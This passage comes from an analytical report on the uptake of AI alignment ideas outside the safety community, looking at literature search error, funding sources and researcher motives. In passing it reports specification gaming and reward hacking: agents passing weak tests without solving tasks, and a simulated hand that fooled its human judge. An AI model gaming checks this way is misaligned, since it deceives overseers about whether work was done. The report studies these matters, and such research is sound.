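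Other groups describe related problems in software testing terms. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites work on "verifier false positives", "inflated success rates" and "benchmark auditing". If an agent passes a weak test without solving the problem, an alignment researcher sees specification gaming, but a software engineer may see a bad test.

A search can also count papers that are about something else. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) has a subsection that distinguishes specification gaming and reward hacking from the paper's own subject, which is a system's inability to tell why people disapproved of a reply when training combines every kind of disapproval into one signal.

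Loose definitions cause similar problems. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* describes reward hacking as apparent success without accomplishing the real task. Taken literally, this includes an agent that misunderstood the instructions and honestly reported that it had finished. Broad search terms make the problem worse. In the first of two stages, Strauss and colleagues labelled a language-model paper "AI safety & reliability" if its title or abstract contained any word from a list that included "control", "evaluation" and "testing".

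### Correcting a count by hand

Precision and recall, used earlier to judge funding databases, also describe these two errors. For a term search, precision is the share of the papers found that are really about the idea. Recall is the share of all papers about the idea that the search finds. A corrected count is then:

estimated papers on the idea = papers found × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a search finds 400 papers. Somebody reads 100 of them, chosen at random, and judges that 80 are about specification gaming. Precision is 80%, so about 320 of the 400 are relevant.

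Recall is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of the missing papers. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which tests a program that looks for mistakes in AI papers, avoids a similar problem by planting 90 errors in 15 papers and counting how many the program catches. For a literature search, one can instead collect relevant papers by another route, such as citations to Krakovna's list, and check how many of them the search found. If it found 36 of 60, recall is 60% and the corrected count is 320 ÷ 0.6, or about 530. With samples this small, the true number could easily be anywhere from about 420 to 670.

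A search with high precision can still miss most of the relevant papers. *Comparing Retrieval Strategies to Capture Interdisciplinary Scientific Research* (2025) cites an earlier study of marine science in which a search by journal had 96% precision but only 30% recall. A search by journal and keyword had 69% precision and 75% recall. By the formula, the first search's total should be multiplied by 3.2 and the second's by 0.92, so the second total is almost right. But nearly a third of the papers in the second search are irrelevant, which matters if somebody then looks up who funded them.

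A second filter, such as the language model that Roytburg and Miller used to screen keyword matches, can raise precision, but it can't raise recall because it only screens papers that matched a keyword.

Changes in recall can also look like growth. Suppose a search found 100 papers four years earlier, with 90% precision and 40% recall, giving a corrected count of 225. Results grew fourfold, from 100 to 400, but the number of papers on the idea grew only about 2.4 times. The rest of the apparent growth came from researchers settling on the name.

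The most serious error in a study of uptake arises if groups with safety funding prefer the alignment field's names for the idea. Suppose a search finds 80% of the papers on the idea from these groups but only 40% of those from other groups. If it finds 80 papers from each, safety-funded groups seem to account for half of the uptake, but the real totals are 100 and 200, so their share is a third. Recall must therefore be estimated separately for the two kinds of group. The estimate for groups without safety funding will probably still be too high, because a list built from citations to alignment papers leaves out groups that don't cite any.

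### Who paid for the work

The table covers the papers that introduced the terms and the later papers discussed above. They came from searches for the terms and are not a random sample. "Not coded" again means that the funding has not been checked.

| Paper | Year | Main term | Subject | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | 2016 | Reward hacking | Research agenda | Not coded |
| Leike and colleagues | 2017 | Reward gaming | Test environments | Not coded |
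| Krakovna and colleagues | 2020 | Specification gaming | Collected examples | Undeclared (company staff) |
| Geirhos and colleagues | 2020 | Shortcut learning | Neural networks | Not coded |
| Skalse and colleagues | 2022 | Reward hacking; reward gaming | Theory | Not coded |
| *Correlated Proxies* | 2024 | Reward hacking | Definition and remedy | Linked: Open Philanthropy |
| Shihab | 2025 | Reward hacking; proxy gaming | Games and simulated robots | Not coded |
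| *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* | 2025 | Reward hacking | Remedy | Not coded |
| *Hack-Verifiable Environments* | 2026 | Reward hacking | Games | Not coded |
| *SpecBench* (2026) | 2026 | Both | Coding agents | Not coded |
| *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* | 2026 | Specification gaming | Language models | Not coded |
| *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* | 2026 | Semantic reward collapse | Theory | Not coded |
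| *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* | 2026 | Reward hacking | Coding models | Not coded |
| *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* | 2026 | Reward hacking | Theory | Not coded |
| *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* | 2026 | Reward hacking | Coding agents | Not coded |
| *Verifier Errors in RLVR* | 2026 | Reward hacking | Answer-checking programs | Not coded |
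| *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* | 2026 | Reward hacking | Coding models | Not coded |
| *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* | 2026 | Reward hacking | Review | Not coded |

Only two of the 18 papers have a funding class, so the table can't show whether unfunded groups have adopted the idea. Reading the other 16 funding statements would take less than an hour at three minutes each. The paper by Skalse and colleagues should be easy to code because NeurIPS was already requiring authors to declare their funding. But one of its four authors is David Krueger, who also co-wrote the ensembles paper discussed earlier, so it would be weak evidence of outside uptake even if it named only public funders. Shihab's paper is a better candidate for such evidence because Shihab works at Iowa State University and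 applies the idea to 15,247 training episodes in games and simulations.

### When an idea stops counting as safety

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows how far an alignment idea can spread. Early work on it is part of the literature on specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the person judging it.

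By one informal tally, the number of arXiv preprints on RLHF and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 275 in 2023 and 1,777 in 2025. The tally is a term count, so it will include some papers that only mention the method and miss others that use it without naming it in the title or abstract. Neither error is likely to explain a seventyfold increase.

Most of these researchers have no reason to call their work safety research, so the AI Safety Research Tracker, which sorts papers by title and abstract, probably leaves many of them out. Its 457 conference papers on alignment training from 2019 to 2026 equal only about a quarter of the preprints in the tally for 2025 alone. (Preprints outnumber conference papers anyway, so the gap doesn't measure how many papers have lost the label.)

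This can make a successful idea look confined to the safety community. Suppose that 1,000 papers use an idea, and only 100 of them are framed as safety research. If 50 of those 100 have a tie to safety philanthropy, and 45 of the other 900 do, counting only the 100 safety papers would give a share of 50%, while the share across all 1,000 is 9.5%.

Something similar may be starting with specification gaming, as research on faulty tests for coding agents grows. Some of the groups doing this research may have taken the idea from alignment research and dropped its name, while others may have found the problem by debugging their own benchmarks. Reading their papers' citations and methods might show which happened, but the label they use isn't enough to tell.

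## Whether money, companies or interest explains the uptake

A few groups in the case studies use alignment ideas but name no safety donor, most clearly Jørgensen and Hansen in their paper on sparse autoencoders. A funding statement shows who paid a group but doesn't explain why the group picked the subject. A company's interest, a public grant or a persistent doctoral student could each lead to the same paper. To choose between these explanations, one can compare the dates of grants and papers and ask the researchers.

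### Whether the money came first

If donors caused the uptake, their funding for a subject should usually come before the papers on it. In 2026 a contributor to one of the field's web forums compiled a dataset to try to date both. It covers 2005 to June 2026 and lists 323 events, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations, along with 129 people and organisations. The contributor sorted the events into 18 research directions and used keyword searches to count preprints.

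Grants and papers rarely increased at the same time. Funding for AI governance (research on law and policy) rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, ahead of publications. Evaluations (tests of what models can do) had no recorded grants before 2024 and have received about $97 million since, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Interpretability had many papers but almost no recorded funding.

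This mismatch may not count against the view that donors steer research, because the way donors choose subjects would also produce it. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) explain in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* that funders linked to effective altruism rank causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. A donor who follows this rule funds subjects with few papers and avoids those that companies or universities already cover. The mismatch therefore doesn't show what donors' money achieved afterwards.

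Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, is more informative because donors did pay for it. Taillandier and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy gave $14 million between 2016 and 2023 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led this research. In the dataset, money for the subject still runs ahead of papers, and the subject has faded. So donors can back an idea for years without many outsiders following. (The keyword search probably undercounts the papers, because the name is newer than the research.)

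The dataset also has only 79 itemised grants, so a single large one can determine when funding appears to have arrived. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of the 2017 total was one grant to OpenAI.

The nearest thing to a natural experiment is the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. It ended the FTX Future Fund, which had given $18.7 million to named AI safety projects that year. If researchers depended on this money, the number of safety papers should have fallen. Instead, preprints doubled from 427 in 2022 to 890 in 2023, then rose to 2,191 in 2024. However, OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the collapse, which confounds the comparison. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also raised its grants from $18.1 million in 2022 to $42.3 million in 2023, which more than replaced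 the lost sum. Because the field never went without money, we can't tell how a loss of funding would have affected it.

### Whether interpretability really outran its funding

The dataset's most striking claim is that attention to interpretability runs about 37 times ahead of its grants. If true, this would be strong evidence that researchers took up interpretability for reasons other than philanthropic money. The calculation works much like the preference ratio for citations:

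lead = preprints on the subject ÷ (average preprints per grant dollar × the subject's grant dollars)

The builder found only $1.04 million in grants for interpretability, so the ratio is sensitive to misclassified grants. If $10 million listed under other headings had paid for interpretability, the ratio would drop from 37 to about 3.5. If about $37 million had, the lead would disappear.

There are several places to look for the missing money:

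- **General support.** A grant to a whole organisation goes under one heading, whatever its staff work on. The dataset puts Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, under AI control. Donors gave it about $32 million from 2021 to 2023, although it had a formal control agenda only by 2023.
- **Unsorted giving.** Open Philanthropy's annual totals add up to about $304 million, but the itemised grants come to $177 million. If a tenth of the difference went to interpretability, the lead would fall to about 3.
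- **Training programmes.** The largest heading is field-building, with $326 million. It includes fellowships, and MATS fellows wrote one of the main critical tests of sparse autoencoders.
- **Company salaries.** Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind developed the current form of sparse autoencoders with their own staff, whom no grant covers. A team of 20 people who cost $500,000 a year each (an invented figure) would add $10 million annually.
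- **Investment.** Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, raised $50 million. The builder kept this separate from grants because investors expect a return, which is reasonable, but it would remove most or all of the lead on its own.

The figure of 37 therefore reflects only grants labelled "interpretability". It doesn't show that the research was cheap or that nobody paid for it.

Between 2021 and 2025, interpretability preprints rose from 69 to 657, a factor of about 9.5. (The Tracker's total of 657 conference papers is the same number by coincidence.) Safety preprints as a whole rose from 351 to 3,813, a factor of about 10.9. If Anthropic's leadership and grantmakers had driven the surge in interpretability, as Hendrycks believes, it should have outgrown the rest of the field, but in these counts it didn't. Whatever increased interpretability work probably increased work on other safety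 subjects too. A general increase in donors' money or the spread of language models could have done that.

### Public money, and when it arrived

The claim that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 comes from the same dataset. Its itemised sums for the whole period are about $339 million from governments and $415 million from philanthropy, so the claim can only hold for the years since 2023. It is doubtful even for those years, because Coefficient Giving's own figures add up to $519 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and 2025, more than all the government money in the dataset.

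Most of the government sums are announced budgets covering several years, not money spent, and some of the money never leaves government. The table lists the main programmes.

| Programme | Timing | Sum | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Frontier AI Taskforce, forerunner of the AI Security Institute | 2023 | £100 million | Built expertise inside government |
| US Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023 | $20 million | Includes $5 million from Open Philanthropy |
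| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Over five years | C$50 million | Budget of a whole institute |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Over four years | A$29.9 million | Budget of a whole institute |
| UK Systemic AI Safety Grants | First announced in 2024 | 20 grants of up to £200,000 | Concerns society and infrastructure more than alignment |
| UK Alignment Project | July 2025, enlarged February 2026 | Over £15 million, then £27 million | Includes company and charitable money |

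Of these programmes, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is the most likely to draw newcomers into alignment. The institute announced it on 30 July 2025 in *Announcing the Alignment Project*. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that the backers also offered computing time from Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, and venture capital for commercial products. The first 60 grants followed on 20 February 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published that day, puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million. That is about a fifth of the £27 million total, so counting the whole fund as government money would include a company's money.

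These grants came too late to explain the rise in safety papers from 2023 to 2025, and too late for nearly all of the papers at the 2026 conferences. The American programme came early enough, but it is small. Even if every $50,000 of its $20 million had paid for a paper that nobody would otherwise have written, it would account for 400 papers, whereas the preprints of 2023 to 2025 exceeded the 2022 level by about 5,600.

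Some public money also funds similar research under other names. *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition* (Ventsias, 2026) describes an institute for trustworthy AI, led by the University of Maryland, that has a $20 million award from NSF and the US standards agency. Its latest grants, of $40,000 to $160,000, support work on autonomous drones and on how people express trust in AI, among other subjects. The safety dataset doesn't list the institute. Whether it should depends on how safety research is defined, which is also why the counts of safety papers differed.

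From 2026 on, public programmes will make the test of uptake harder to interpret. A group with an Alignment Project grant may have no tie to safety philanthropy, but it is still paid to work on alignment. Coders who class papers as other-funded should therefore also record whether the grant was for alignment.

### The rival explanations

At least five things other than undetected safety funding could lead a group to take up an alignment idea. They often work together, but each would leave somewhat different evidence.

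| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Spread of language models after late 2022 | Uptake jumps in 2023 among groups with no new money, mainly for ideas that apply to language models |
| Company grants and hiring | Uptake concentrates on faults that damage products, and shrinks sharply without company-flagged papers |
| New public programmes | Uptake begins a year or two after the awards, and papers name the grants |
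| Student demand | Students lead the papers, and supervisors drop the subject when those students graduate |
| Merit of the ideas | Groups keep using an idea after the fashion passes, or apply it where they have no chatbot to improve |

Language models best fit the timing of the uptake. Preprints on human feedback and related methods rose from 43 in 2022 to 275 in 2023, too soon for most new grants to have had much effect. Language models gave researchers a common object of study, and alignment ideas described its faults. Some of these ideas were also affordable to test. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that interpretability suits universities because it doesn't require the largest models and lends itself to publishable papers. A professor who needs publications and has a modest computing budget could choose interpretability for those reasons alone.

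But the spread of language models better explains why researchers looked for ideas than which ideas they chose. A group that wanted to understand a chatbot in 2023 could have used older interpretability methods, and many did. The spread of language models also can't explain why a group would still use sparse autoencoders in 2026, after simpler methods had beaten them on several tests.

A paper's list of grants can miss company influence. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) lists Flemish, European, American and British public funders in its acknowledgments, and no safety donor. But one author held an Apple fellowship, and OpenAI supplied credits for the experiments. One of the American grant numbers begins with "FAI", which probably refers to the fairness programme that Amazon co-sponsored. The paper is other-funded, but three companies may have contributed to it.

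Researchers can also attract funding because of work they have already done. Hagendorff and Meding worry that researchers may bend their agendas towards industry funding, but they also note that already successful researchers attract industry partners, who bring them further success. A company might therefore support a group because the group had already published on overoptimization. To tell which came first, a coder would have to compare the date of the group's first paper on the idea with the date of the company's first payment.

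Job prospects are another incentive, and they don't appear in acknowledgments. According to Transformer, the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. A student who hopes to work there has a reason to learn about reward models, even if no company funds their lab.

Critics go further. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes one, Dai, who argues that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". The follow-ups on overoptimization, which left the adversarial case alone, give this some support. The original work may have been less commercial. Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote it, told Transformer that at OpenAI he was "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure, and that there was still room for research with no obvious commercial use. (He added that this is probably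 harder now.)

Student demand has grown quickly. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. But student demand isn't independent of philanthropy, because donors linked to effective altruism fund MATS and have supported other ways for students to encounter alignment. For example, a student might discover alignment at a donor-funded reading group and persuade a supervisor to let them work on it. The donors would then have influenced the research, even though neither the student nor the supervisor would have a grant to declare.

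An idea's merit is the hardest explanation to observe, and it can't be inferred by ruling out the others because nobody can rule out all of them. The best indirect signs of merit so far are that researchers kept using sparse autoencoders after DeepMind stepped back and that protein researchers adopted them. Fashion could still explain the protein work, since methods often spread from language research to biology whether or not they work well there.

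### What researchers say about their reasons

The most accessible testimony is in Transformer's article on AI safety's insularity. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving. The article criticises the community that Coefficient Giving supports, so the funding hasn't obviously softened it, but it may have affected which critics the reporter knew to call.

Naomi Saphra, of Harvard's Kempner Institute, says in the article that academics used to regard alignment with the suspicion they would feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion", but that now "academia is not hurting for students". Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says that people have usually seen a big paper on social media before it is presented at a conference, which weakens the incentive to publish at conferences.

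In 2023 David Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at the usual machine learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. This helps to explain slow uptake, because an academic who read only conference papers would have missed their ideas, however good.

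None of the three is an outsider explaining their own reasons for adopting an alignment idea. Gleave runs a safety non-profit, and Krueger co-wrote two of the papers in the case studies. Saphra is closest to the academic side, but she describes her colleagues' students and habits, and people are often wrong about why others do things.

Taillandier and colleagues come closer to first-hand evidence of motives. Their material on AI safety draws on 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 with people in effective altruism, the study of existential risk and transhumanism (the movement to change the human condition through technology), and on 15 later interviews.

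A graduate student in computer science at first rejected the arguments for AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind because of population ethics, which asks how much future people's lives should count. He took up the subject for moral reasons, which funding records would not show.

A computer science professor had decided against safety research, although he suspected that a better person would do more of it. "If I did, I would stop getting funding", he said, and he would have had to support fewer students. Mainstream funders discouraged uptake in his case, and a study of published papers would miss this because he never wrote the papers. If his experience was common, groups without safety funding that took up alignment at that time probably lost other funding by doing so, which makes them better evidence of real interest than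 groups that adopt it in 2026, when public programmes offer money and students ask for the topic.

The article states that Open Philanthropy gave $211 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley between 2016 and 2023, out of a total of more than $270 million for AI safety research. The forum dataset records an initial grant of $5.6 million over two years. Subtracting the $211 million and the article's sums for OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute from the total would leave about $15 million for everyone else, but the dataset shows Open Philanthropy giving roughly $25 million to Redwood Research alone. The Berkeley figure is probably a mistake, and it is too unreliable to use as evidence that donors bought academic interest on that scale.

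The study of the field's epistemic culture, its shared ways of producing knowledge, looks at the community rather than at individual motives. A talk notice from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy lists the researchers as Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety have merged into one community, whose members are now spread across companies, universities and policy organisations.

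Their argument describes a non-financial tie to the alignment community. They imagine an undergraduate who joins a student society, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and chooses a career accordingly. If the student became a professor with ordinary public grants, a coder would class their papers as other-funded, even though the professor would still be a member of the alignment community rather than an outsider persuaded by its ideas.

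Ahmed and colleagues also have a point of view. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* quotes them as writing that the community's proposals have "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions". Their study appeared in a special journal issue. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors believe that a few wealthy industrialists constrain what computer scientists can publish. This doesn't make the study wrong, but Ahmed and colleagues were more likely to notice influence than indifference.

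### What interviews can establish, and the missing survey

An interview can show that a motive exists and how it works in one person's life, but not how common it is. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), a dissertation based on 12 interviews with machine learning researchers, explicitly uses them to illustrate the range of experiences, not to draw conclusions about how industry and academic researchers differ across the field.

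Twelve interviews are few, even for finding out which motives exist. If a tenth of all researchers had chosen a topic because of a company's money, a random sample of 12 would include none of them about 28% of the time. Real samples are rarely random, and Taillandier and colleagues mostly interviewed members of the movement they were studying. Such a sample would include few of the researchers this question is about, who used an alignment idea once for an ordinary reason.

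People may also give more flattering reasons afterwards. Few professors would tell an interviewer that they took up a topic for the money, and some whose interest began with a grant may sincerely remember the interest as coming first. Interviews are therefore most convincing when somebody admits to an unflattering motive, as the professor did, or when the dates of grants and papers support the account.

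A survey could measure how common each motive is, but no published survey appears to ask academics why they work on alignment. The closest is *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which asked machine learning researchers how familiar they were with AI safety and how much priority it deserved. On a scale from 0 to 4, average familiarity was 2.22 among 217 academics and 2.31 among 77 researchers in industry, a difference well within sampling error. Researchers who knew more about safety thought it deserved only slightly more priority. Academics had therefore heard of the subject by then, but they may not have used any of its ideas.

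*Optimists at Heart* (2022) surveyed researchers about why they study AI for games. It invited 114 first authors from two 2021 conferences to take part and to pass the survey on to their co-authors. The study separated people's reasons for doing a project from their reasons for staying in the field. The same distinction would be useful for alignment. A group may run one experiment on reward hacking because its own training run went wrong, without wanting to become safety researchers.

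The survey received 27 responses, and its write-up advised readers to treat the numbers as anecdotal. With so few responses, a result of 50% could reflect a true figure anywhere from about 31% to 69%, even if the respondents were typical of the field. They may not have been, since people who enjoy their subject are probably more willing to answer a survey about why they chose it.
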